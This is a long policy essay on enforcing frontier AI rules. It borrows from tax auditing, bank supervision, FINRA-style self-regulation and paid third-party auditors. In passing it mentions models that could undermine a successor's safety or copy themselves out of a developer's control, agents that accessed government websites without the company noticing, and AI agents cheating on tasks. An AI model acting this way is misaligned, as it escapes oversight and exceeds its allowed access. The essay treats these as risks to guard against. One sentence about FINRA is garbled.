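Suppose a developer declares that its largest training run of the year took 5 × 10²⁵ operations, half the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Its cloud company reports renting it 50,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they could have done about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. The agency would then know which company to question and which logs to request. The difference would not prove that the developer lied, since it may have used the chips for small experiments or for serving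 customers.

A developer could hide a large training run by dividing it between two cloud companies. *Certified Safe* would require permission for runs near the threshold as well as above it, to stop firms from splitting a model's training between two orders. It would also have the agency audit large data centres, routinely or at random. With the cloud companies' reports in one place, the agency could add the two orders together.

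Incident data would be harder to match. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires a company to investigate a serious incident involving its high-risk system, but does not specifically require it to report what it found. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models face more structured reporting under the code of practice. A victim can tell the agency that an incident happened, but the agency would need the developer's findings to learn whether a skipped test or a weak safeguard caused it.

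### What the Danish experiment implies

The best evidence on why matching matters comes from Denmark. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?* (2011), Henrik Kleven and colleagues describe an experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The tax authority thoroughly audited a randomly chosen half and did not audit the other half. The next year it sent letters warning of an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups. Some letters said an audit was certain, and others said that half of the recipients would be audited.

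The audits found an evasion rate of 0.3 per cent on income that an employer, bank or other third party had reported, and 37 per cent on income that only the taxpayer had reported, according to a 2010 working paper on the experiment. Third parties had reported about 95 per cent of income, so overall evasion was only about 2 per cent. By these figures, the remaining 5 per cent of income accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the evasion.

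Earlier audits and warning letters both made people declare more self-reported income. Neither affected how much they declared of the income that third parties had reported, because they were already declaring nearly all of it. Higher tax rates increased evasion, but only slightly compared with how much they increased legal tax avoidance. If developers behave similarly, stricter rules may lead more of them to reorganise their training runs to stay below a threshold than to lie about them.

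The Danish tax experiment gives an AI agency a good reason to ask who, besides the developer, could confirm each line of a safety return. But its findings about taxpayers may not apply to AI companies, and it counted only the evasion that auditors found.

| Claim in the return | Who else has evidence | What the evidence leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a training run | Cloud company or chip seller | A sale shows how many chips a company has, not how it used them |
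| Harm to customers or other firms | Victims, insurers, security companies | The cause may be inside the developer's systems |
| Results of a safety test | Outside evaluator, if one took part | Tests that the developer ran alone |
| Internal use of an unreleased model | Employees | They may be afraid to speak up |

Outside evidence is weaker for the facts that matter most for safety. A cloud bill can confirm that a company trained a large model, but it cannot show whether the model helped testers design a virus. An agency would therefore learn little about danger by matching developers' reports against outside records. It should spend most of its examiners' time on test results and internal use, where only the developer has the records.

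The agency could also get more information from third parties. If an outside laboratory tested a model for dangerous capabilities and sent the result straight to the agency, the developer would have as little opportunity to misreport it as Danish employees have to misreport salaries that their employers report to the tax authority. This would work only if the laboratory did not depend on the developer's goodwill, which is a problem whenever a company pays its own auditor.

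### Auditing a tax on tokens

The most detailed design for tax-style matching in AI comes from a proposal to raise revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research on a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models read and write. They worry that AI will replace workers whose wages governments now tax. At a rate of 10 per cent, an AI company that billed a customer $1 for tokens would owe 10 cents to the customer's country, even if the model ran elsewhere.

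An AI company could cheat by under-reporting tokens. It might count the same text in a different way, leave out the hidden tokens a model uses to reason, or secretly substitute a cheaper model. Irwin and colleagues would make the company that supplies the computing power check the count, in up to three stages:

1. The supplier compares the reported tokens with its own logs, without seeing inside the model.
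2. If that fails, the AI company pays a standard rate based on average use of that type of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil.
3. If the standard rate fails too, an auditor gets access to the process that generates the text and counts the tokens there.

The first two stages do not work yet because researchers have not found a reliable way to count tokens from outside a model or to set the standard rates. For now, every audit would have to go to the third stage, which companies resist because it exposes their intellectual property. A business that runs a downloaded model on its own machines would escape all the checks. When one company owns both the model and the data centre, Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to the combined company, but its logs would then be self-reported, which the Danish results suggest would make them much weaker evidence.

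A safety regulator could not copy the second stage directly, because an average safety score for similar models would not show how safe a particular model is. It could adopt the underlying principle that missing records should count against whoever failed to keep them. If a developer could not produce the results of a required test, the regulator could treat the test as failed until the developer ran it again.

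### When a fine deters

The economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo modelled tax evasion as a gamble in 1972. In their model, a taxpayer who hides income pays nothing on it if she gets away with it and a penalty rate if she does not. She hides some income if the probability of detection times the penalty rate is less than the ordinary tax rate. For a company deciding whether to break a rule, the corresponding condition for compliance is

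p × F > S

where p is the detection probability, F is the penalty and S is what the company saves by breaking the rule. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a developer $50 million and the agency has a 10 per cent chance of finding out. The penalty must then exceed $500 million. If the agency also makes the developer run the missing test, that cost counts towards the $500 million.

A company may gain much more from skipping the test than the test would have cost. If skipping it lets the company release a model a month before its rivals, and the head start is worth $500 million, the penalty would have to exceed $5 billion. It would have to be larger still if the agency looked for violations only after an accident. With a 1 per cent chance of an accident, and an even chance of tracing it to the missing test, the probability of detection would be 0.5 per cent. The penalty would then have to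 exceed $10 billion to outweigh even the original $50 million.

Current penalties for frontier developers are far from these figures in two of the three main laws.

| Law | Maximum fine | Expected fine at 10% detection |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $100,000 |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $100,000, then $300,000 |
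| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $60 million for a company with a turnover of $20 billion |

Even if California caught every violation, a $1 million fine would not outweigh a saving of $50 million. A prosecutor might count several violations in one case, but at 10 per cent detection it would take 500 violations for the expected fines to match the saving. The fines of $10 million and $30 million in the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would also have been too small.

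The maximum European fine rises with a company's turnover. If regulators caught 10 per cent of violations, the maximum would deter a violation that saved $50 million only if the company's turnover was above roughly $17 billion. For a company with a turnover of $5 billion, the maximum would be $150 million, so regulators would have to catch more than a third of violations to deter the same saving. The Act's better-known maximum of 7 per cent applies only to banned practices such as social scoring. All of these figures are maximums, and a regulator or court may impose much less.

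Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, count the loss of reputation as part of the penalty for getting caught, along with the fine. Their example uses India's data-protection law, which allows fines of up to 2.5 billion rupees. They assume that complying costs 100 million rupees a year and that a scandal would cost another billion. On these figures, a company should comply if it has more than about a 3 per cent chance of suffering a breach and being punished for it. They conclude that a regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine.

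That conclusion depends on India's fine being 25 times the assumed cost of compliance. In the California example the fine is a fiftieth of the saving, so it could not deter developers on its own even if every violation were detected. Nearly all the deterrence would have to come from damage to the developer's reputation. Customers may care a great deal if a skipped test leads to a disaster, but probably less if an auditor finds only that a file is missing.

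### Choosing what to inspect

Darapaneni and colleagues also give a formula for the chance that repeated audits find a fault. Suppose a developer has n controls, which are routine safeguards such as requiring two people to approve any copying of a model's weights. Each year an auditor inspects m of them, chosen at random, and notices a fault in an inspected control with probability d. The chance of finding one particular faulty control within c yearly audits is

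1 − (1 − dm/n)ᶜ

If an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fault in each one it inspects, the chance of finding a single faulty control in the first year is 0.8 × 8/20, or 32 per cent. The fault has a 68 per cent chance of escaping each audit, so the chance of finding it within three audits is 1 − 0.68³, or about 69 per cent. A company with three faulty controls would have about a 70 per cent chance of being caught on at least one of them in the first year.

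The formula works only if the auditor draws a new sample each year. If the auditor inspected the same 8 controls every time, the developer could safely neglect the other 12. Faults must also remain detectable until a later audit. If the law doesn't require developers to keep their records long enough, an audit in the third year cannot reveal that a developer skipped a test in the first.

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend improving d or choosing the controls better, rather than hiring more auditors. Automated checks may well be cheaper than people, but the formula supports this advice less than they suggest. In their example d is already 0.8, and raising it to 1 would increase the first-year chance of detection only to 40 per cent, while doubling the number of inspections would increase it to 64 per cent. Better targeting could help about as much as more inspections. If the auditor could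 pick 8 controls that had a 70 per cent chance of including the faulty one, the first-year chance would be 56 per cent.

A company that learns how an auditor chooses targets can cheat where inspection is less likely. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) studies an auditor who can inspect only one of several targets and announces the odds of inspecting each. The audited party sees these odds and then picks the violation that benefits it most. The auditor also sets the punishment, but harsher punishments hurt the auditor too. The paper gives an efficient way to calculate a nearly optimal combination of odds and punishment, and mentions detecting tax evasion as one use of such audits.

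The odds of each examination determine how large the penalty must be. For example, a developer might save $50 million by skipping safety tests or $20 million by neglecting security, while the agency can examine only one of the two each year. If the agency chooses by coin toss, the penalty must exceed $100 million to deter skipping the tests. If it examines the tests five times in seven and security twice in seven, any penalty above $70 million deters both violations. The agency can publish these odds without weakening the scheme, as long as nobody knows which examination will come next.

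Timing should be unpredictable for the same reason. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulates companies that try to outwit different audit schedules over 12 rounds. One auditor checks once, another every third round and another in random rounds. A fourth starts with two audits and switches to auditing every round after a suspicious result. A fifth flags any report based on fewer than 500 cases, which would stop a developer from testing the hiring program on too few applicants to reveal a gap between groups.

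*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models inspections of whether companies have removed people's data from trained models. When violations are nearly undetectable, an auditor who weighs the cost of inspections does best not to inspect at all. As violations become easier to detect, the auditor should inspect more, up to a point, after which it can inspect less and still catch a growing share of them. An agency should therefore develop a usable test before it relies on audits to enforce a rule, or companies will learn that it does not inspect them.

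### Fryer's menu of tracks

Blocki and colleagues assume that harsh punishment harms the auditor, for instance by making people fearful and less productive. The economist Roland Fryer gives an example from hiring in *The Economics of Regulating AI*, an opinion article from March 2026. He says he is working with companies that abandoned hiring algorithms because the legal risk was not worth it, even though the algorithms chose more on merit than people did. He does not name the companies, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

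Fryer's remedy is to let companies choose between two regulatory tracks, so that their choice reveals how risky they are. On one track, a company would give a certified auditor full access and face lighter rules in return. On the other, it could keep its secrets but would face strict liability, with penalties that matched the harm to society. A safe company would have little to fear from the auditor, while a risky one would prefer to pay for the damage it caused. Scherer's 2016 proposal offered a similar choice between certification and strict liability.

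Suppose the open track costs any company $20 million, and a company caught hiding a serious danger on that track loses another $500 million. On the liability track, a safe company expects to pay $30 million in damages and a risky one $200 million. The safe company therefore chooses the open track. If the auditor finds hidden dangers 60 per cent of the time, the open track would cost the risky company an expected $320 million, so it chooses liability. But if the auditor finds them only 30 per cent of the time, the expected cost falls to $170 million, so the risky company also chooses the open track, and its choice no longer distinguishes it from the safe companies.

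The menu therefore reduces the number of companies that need close attention, but it still depends on good audits, which in this example must find at least 36 per cent of hidden dangers. The menu also assumes that companies know how risky they are, but a start-up still learning what its model can do may not. A company that could not pay for a disaster would also find the liability track cheap.

### Few developers, vague duties and unpayable harm

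Random selection is most useful to an authority with millions of taxpayers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that between five and ten American firms are building frontier systems, so an agency could examine all of them every year. Tax authorities do something similar with their biggest corporate taxpayers, and may examine the same company year after year.

Random selection would still be useful for choosing what to examine within each company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits of whether people at an AI developer still understand the research that AI does for them. Auditors would choose some work because it showed signs of too little human review, and other work at random so that the results could reveal trends. If a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure.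 If only 5 per cent would fail, that chance drops to 58 per cent, and it would take 90 audits to raise it to 99 per cent.

The tax model fits the makers of ordinary high-risk products better, since there are many more of them. European companies will assess their own hiring programs, much as taxpayers calculate their own tax. If authorities retested 200 randomly chosen programs and found 20 that did not match their declarations, they could estimate that about 10 per cent of all declarations were wrong, give or take 4 percentage points. They could then compare error rates between countries or years, and decide whether self-assessment was good enough.

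Another difficulty is that there is no definite standard for "adequate" safety testing. Taxpayers and examiners argue about deductions, but they agree that the law requires a particular sum. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that, four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, there was still no settled definition of the incidents that companies must report. A rule that unclear leaves developers unsure whether they have complied and makes violations hard for auditors to prove.

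Some duties are nearly as definite as a tax bill. An auditor can check whether a company declared a training run, kept its test results or reported a loss of control within 72 hours. SB 53 also prohibits large developers from violating their own published safety frameworks. An auditor can check compliance with these frameworks, but the rule gives developers a reason to promise little. Fixed minimum requirements would reduce this problem, but someone would have to write them.

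The most serious limit of the comparison is that a tax authority can usually repair the damage from evasion, while an AI regulator may not be able to repair the damage from a failed safeguard. A tax authority that catches an evader collects the missing money, with interest and a penalty, and a government can tolerate some evasion it never finds. In the earlier example, a faulty control still had a 31 per cent chance of going undetected through three yearly audits. That may be tolerable if the control keeps paperwork in order, but not if it is the only thing preventing the theft of a model that can help make a biological weapon. A fine could not undo an epidemic, so for dangers of this kind an agency would need the power to inspect the safeguard and order repairs before anything went wrong.

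## Supervision on the model of banking and securities regulators

A large bank can fail within days, so bank regulators assign examiners who follow it all year and can demand changes before it breaks any law. American brokers answer first to FINRA, a self-regulatory organisation that they fund and the SEC oversees. People who want closer oversight of AI developers than an annual audit provides have borrowed from both designs.

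### How bank examiners work

An American bank needs a charter, or licence to operate, from the federal government or a state. In return it must let examiners read internal documents, question staff and sit in on meetings. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the routine. The largest banks send daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports to examiners, who spend most of their time reading them. The examiners mainly judge whether the bank has good procedures for managing risk, and check the underlying data if a report seems incomplete or misleading. In 2014 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. A team that stays with one bank learns its habits, and may hear of a problem before it appears in an official report.

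Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, ability to pay out cash, and exposure to changes in the market. They keep the ratings confidential because news of a bad one could lead depositors to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve also runs stress tests on the largest banks, calculating whether each would still have enough capital after its losses in a hypothetical severe recession.

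When examiners find a problem, they usually start with a private letter to the bank. If that fails, they can ask the board to sign an agreement, and then issue a formal order. An order can cost a bank much more than a fine. In 2018, after Wells Fargo employees opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, a cap that lasted seven years. An AI regulator could similarly bar a developer from training a larger model until it had fixed a problem.

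### What examiners would look at inside an AI company

Peter Wills makes the fullest argument for supervising AI developers this way in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, written for the research organisation GovAI. Under his scheme, the law would forbid a company to train a model using more than a certain amount of computing power unless it submitted to supervision. Supervisors would start by collecting regular reports and spreading good safety practices among companies. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, order changes to a model or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills's main argument is that nobody yet knows which detailed rules to write, and supervisors can change what they ask for as they learn.

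His longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, recommends supervision only if no other kind of regulation can do the job, the job matters enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could succeed. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions. It is hard to be sure that it meets the first, because no country has yet tried compulsory audits like those in the FRONTIER Act and found them inadequate.

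The best reason to have examiners inside AI companies is that the companies use their newest models before selling them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call this internal deployment a key source of risk. A model that helps with AI research could undermine the safety of its successor or copy itself out of the company's control.

Suppose a developer gives an unreleased model to its research staff in February and plans to sell it in August. A 30-day release review would not begin until July, but an examiner could ask in February which computers the model can reach and who approved that access. In April she could read the record of the model's actions and find that a monitoring program had raised an alarm that nobody followed up. She could then question managers about the alarm as bank examiners do, asking "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

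*Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests that examiners see whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on. That would include the model's written reasoning, logs of its outputs, and a version of the model without safeguards, which shows what it could do for someone who got past them. Examiners could also try to repeat a safety test that gave a surprising result. They would not have access to the company's training algorithms, which are valuable secrets and would be of little use to supervisors.

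Examiners who rely on a company's records will miss some of what the company misses. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed Commerce Department and SEC websites in the middle of the year. The company had not noticed. An examiner who read its incident reports that summer would have found nothing about the access, though one who searched the agents' logs might have found it. FINRA does something similar for the stock market. It receives automated reports of every transaction and uses software to look for manipulation, though this kind of software finds patterns that somebody thought to look for.

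Ratings and stress tests would be harder to copy. A bank's capital is a sum of money, and examiners can calculate how much of it a recession would destroy. AI has no comparable measure of safety. Examiners could still stage an emergency, for example by having an employee try to copy a model's weights, and time how long the company took to stop the attempt. They would learn how well the company handles that kind of theft, but perhaps little about other kinds. They could probably publish more than bank examiners do, because a poor safety rating might drive away some of a developer's customers but would not start a run, as a poor bank rating could. They would have to keep the details of a security weakness secret until the company had fixed it.

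Supervising about five companies with teams as large as the Federal Reserve's would take 75 to 100 examiners. If each cost $1 million a year, roughly what a good AI engineer earns, the total would be at most $100 million. Anthropic alone spent nearly a hundred times that on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. Bank regulators commonly charge the firms they supervise, and AI developers could afford to pay for their supervision too.

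### Seeing a problem and acting late

Close supervision did not prevent the financial crisis of 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate, concluded in 2011 that regulators had ample powers but often chose not to use them. Regulators kept rating troubled institutions as safe and sound, and in many cases downgraded them only shortly before their collapse.

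Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 even though its examiners had seen many of its problems. The bank had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. According to the Federal Reserve's own review, published that April, examiners noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but made no formal demand about them until November 2022. In August 2022 they downgraded the bank and started drafting an agreement to make its managers fix their failings, but had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later. By then the bank had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

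On 9 March depositors withdrew $42 billion, and they were ready to withdraw about $100 billion more the next day. The review blamed the bank's managers first. It also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not acted forcefully enough on the problems they knew about. Examiners said they had felt pressure to lighten the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

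An AI supervisor could make the same mistake and have less time to correct it, because a thief can copy a model's weights in far less than seven months. Congress could set a deadline in advance. For example, a company that had not fixed a serious security flaw within 60 days would have to stop training new models unless the supervisor justified an extension in writing.

Since 1991, American banking law has automatically placed increasingly severe restrictions on a bank as its capital falls below set levels. The rule did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital looked healthy because accounting rules let it value many of its bonds at what it had paid for them. An AI rule that depended on a safety score could fail in the same way if the score measured the wrong thing. A regulator could more easily establish whether a company has repaired a known fault.

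These failures may make supervision look worse than it is. When a bank fixes a problem after a private letter, the public doesn't hear about it, so the public record contains the disasters but few of the successes. Discretion can produce hasty decisions as well as late ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department gave Anthropic ninety minutes to cut off foreign users of Fable 5. Examiners who already knew the model might have told the department within hours how serious the bypass was.

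### How FINRA polices brokers

Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves in 1934, and the Maloney Act of 1938 extended this approach to brokers who traded elsewhere. The government's role then grew, according to an August 2026 article from the Cato Institute. William O. Douglas, an early chairman of the SEC, wanted the government to "keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door". In 1975, after gaps had emerged in the exchanges' self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC much more power to review and change their rules. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

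Firms that trade securities for the public generally have to join FINRA. At the end of 2023 it had about 3,300 member firms, which employed more than 600,000 brokers. Its staff write rules, examine firms and bring charges against offenders. It can fine, suspend or expel them. A firm that loses can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Most self-regulators in the securities business make and enforce rules, but GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) counts FINRA among the few that also judge disputes.

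Member firms pay for FINRA's work through fees. To limit their influence, FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The SEC must approve FINRA's new rules and can rewrite existing ones.

FINRA's record as an enforcer is mixed. In 2023 it imposed about $88 million in fines. Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to meet their obligations. FINRA also gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", but it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG has a stake in the question because it advises law firms that sue over securities, but FINRA's decision not toTheir use of the power still needs explaining.

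*Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how such a body might regulate AI. Any developer with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ operations would have to join. The body would test models before deployment, including those meant only for internal use, and audit how developers choose data and train their models. A government agency built around CAISI's testing staff would supervise the body. The agency could ask for a rule by a deadline and write its own if the industry failed to produce a good one. Suppliers of computing power would fund the body through a charge, so no developer could threaten to withhold its contribution. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

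The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, already coordinates some safety work. In April 2026 its members included every major American laboratory except xAI. It has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government supervisor, according to a Lawfare article published that month.

Even a well-designed copy of FINRA would work differently in AI, because there are so few leading developers. FINRA can expel a small brokerage, and its customers will find another. A threat to expel one of five AI developers would be hard to believe, for the same reason that a threat to revoke its licence would be. Thomas expects developers to support enforcement because each wants its rivals examined. They may do so where a rule hurts one company more than the others, but five companies could also agree fairly easily on rules that burden none of them.

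### Can a private body use public power?

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had reviewed the case. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business. A private AI body that could keep a model off the market would have similar power, so the courts might require a government agency to confirm its refusals before they took effect. The developer would then have to wait for both the private body and the agency to decide.

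Morgan (2026) argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* that FINRA itself is unconstitutional because its officials enforce federal law but were not appointed in the way the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires for officers who wield federal authority. He works for the Washington Legal Foundation, which made the same argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*.

Thomas writes that since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. He sees a private board, which the president could not control, as the best protection against sudden changes of policy. Morgan considers this independence, one of the main attractions of Thomas's plan, a legal defect because voters can hold a president responsible but not a private board. Having the government appoint the board might answer Morgan's objection,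 but would also give the White House more influence over it. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

The Cato Institute article proposes splitting the work among several private bodies. One for cyberattacks might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and one for biological risks to the health department. They could test models and set technical standards, but only a government agency could impose penalties or make the final decision to block a release. This would reduce the constitutional problem, since a private body that only gives advice needs less supervision. However, a general-purpose model would need to satisfy several bodies, and a danger that none of them was responsible for might get no attention. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for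 AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a paper by the legal scholar Kevin Frazier. He accepts that officials lack the expertise and speed to do the testing alone, but warns that advocates of private regulators may not fully acknowledge such regulators' past failures or the constitutional barriers.

### Five design questions

Nine days after Hassabis proposed a FINRA-like body, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* set out what his proposal had left open. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Duffy wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at NIST.

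| Question | What could go wrong | Their suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Companies may influence people they pay, as with credit ratings before 2008 | Separate standards, testing tools and evaluation, with different funding |
| National security | Test results may be dangerous secrets, and spies will want them | A small intelligence team advises on tests but does not write them; three levels of disclosure |
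| Legitimacy | Allies may distrust an American industry body; the public may feel it ignores jobs and privacy | Seats for allied governments and public-interest groups |
| Access and talent | Evaluators see only what a company shows them, and most experts work in industry | Tie funding to access, including to unreleased models; make evaluation a career |
| Measurement | Benchmarks saturate, and models change after a test | Certify procedures and continuous monitoring; call early results provisional |

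The most important suggestion is to make evaluation more independent of AI companies. One group would decide what "safe" and "tested" mean, without funding from those companies. The companies would pay for the tools that all evaluators share. Organisations with a record of public service would do the testing, for instance RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group.

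The first group might limit cheating by AI agents to 5 per cent of runs. The companies would pay for software that sets the tasks and records the results, and RAND would run it on each model. No company could then change the limit or choose a more lenient examiner. A company might still gain by making the software worse at detecting cheating, so somebody independent would have to check the software too.

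Nguyen and colleagues do not say where neutral funding for the standards would come from. Thomas's charge on computing power would apparently not qualify, because AI companies would pay much of it. Ordinary government funding would qualify, but Congress would have to keep providing it.

Checking a developer's procedures instead of measuring its models has the same weakness as a management certificate, since good procedures do not guarantee a good model. A regulator could check procedures continuously and also publish dated test results for each model, with margins of error.

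### Steele's objection and the replies

Graham Steele, a senior fellow at the Roosevelt Institute and a Treasury official under President Biden, says self-regulation can be "a small part of a broader regulatory framework" (quoted in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Art of Evading Regulation*, 2026). His article *Financial Crises Teach Us ...* (2026) warns against locking in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

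Six days after Steele's article appeared, AI executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at a White House lunch. By Görgen's account, the commitment recommends internal controls, leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and makes no public authority responsible for receiving reports or imposing penalties. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objected that companies could define the scope of their own oversight. Because the commitment relies entirely on self-regulation, Steele's warning applies to it fully.

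Thomas's proposal differs because a government agency could write rules, enforce them directly and punish the self-regulator for failing to act. His earlier article, *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, concedes that industry might capture the self-regulator but replies that every system runs this risk, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby out of public view. He also argues that Congress could give an ordinary agency high salaries and faster procedures but never has, whereas it has repeatedly created self-regulators with both. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) makes a conservative case on similar grounds, arguing that federal rulemaking is too slow for frontier AI.

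These replies are good reasons to prefer a supervised body to a weak agency, but they do not settle what should exist alongside it. A dishonest broker has to worry about the SEC and state regulators as well as FINRA. Thomas would let AI companies form a voluntary version of the body before Congress passes a law, and until then it would operate mostly alone. The companies might then tell Congress that the problem was solved. A law that created the supervisor and the self-regulator together would avoid this.

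### New York's office

New York has put its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

The office created by New York's RAISE Act reports to the state's superintendent of financial services and can write rules to carry out the Act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* says the office will evaluate large developers, and the state's attorney general can sue those that make false statements or fail to report. The office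 can enforce some duties itself and may accept federal rules in place of the state's incident reports, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The office does not approve models before release.

In early December 2026 the law had not yet taken effect, so the office had no enforcement record. The law gives it powers closer to those of an agency that collects reports than to those of a bank supervisor. How closely it can supervise developers will depend largely on whether its rules let staff ask follow-up questions about models that companies use only internally, and on how many people it hires. A handful of officials could read incident reports, but could not follow five developers as closely as the Federal Reserve follows large banks.

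The AI office has colleagues in the department who know how to examine a complicated company and have seen supervision fail. The department closed Signature Bank, which it supervised, two days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The AI office may get little chance to use that experience, because the FRONTIER Act would override much of the state law the office exists to enforce.

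## Private auditors and certifiers: who pays them and who checks them

A regulator without enough staff to examine AI developers can authorise private firms to do it. Europe's notified bodies already certify products this way, and the FRONTIER Act would use licensed verifiers. Private firms can match AI companies' salaries more easily than a government can, and they can hire faster when the work increases. An auditor with several clients can also compare their safeguards and pass on methods that work.

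The company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest. Suppose a developer pays an auditor $1 million a year, and the auditor finds that the developer ran its safety tests badly. If the auditor reports this, it may lose next year's contract to a more lenient competitor. It can protect the contract without lying by running fewer tests, accepting a weak explanation or softening its criticism.

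### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on this conflict comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India that has required outside audits of highly polluting plants since 1996. An auditor visits each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures its pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The original rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for filing inaccurate reports.

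But the plants chose and paid their auditors. They paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average, while a full set of measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some measurements.

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of another system, which the researchers ran with the regulator. They randomly put about half of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat under new rules for 2009 and 2010.

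| Change | How it worked |
|---|---|
| Assignment | The researchers chose each plant's auditor at random |
| Payment | A central fund paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit |
| Back-checks | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks |
| Bonus, second year only | The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

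Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to take readings at a sample of plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of those plants met the limit for particulates, the fine particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention, compared with 19 per cent of the colleges' readings.

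Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39 per cent of the auditors' particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the colleges' readings.

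About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mostly because they discharged less pollution into water. The reduction came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 per cent of cases where the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold.

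Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they could not measure how much each contributed, but reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have started colluding with auditors.

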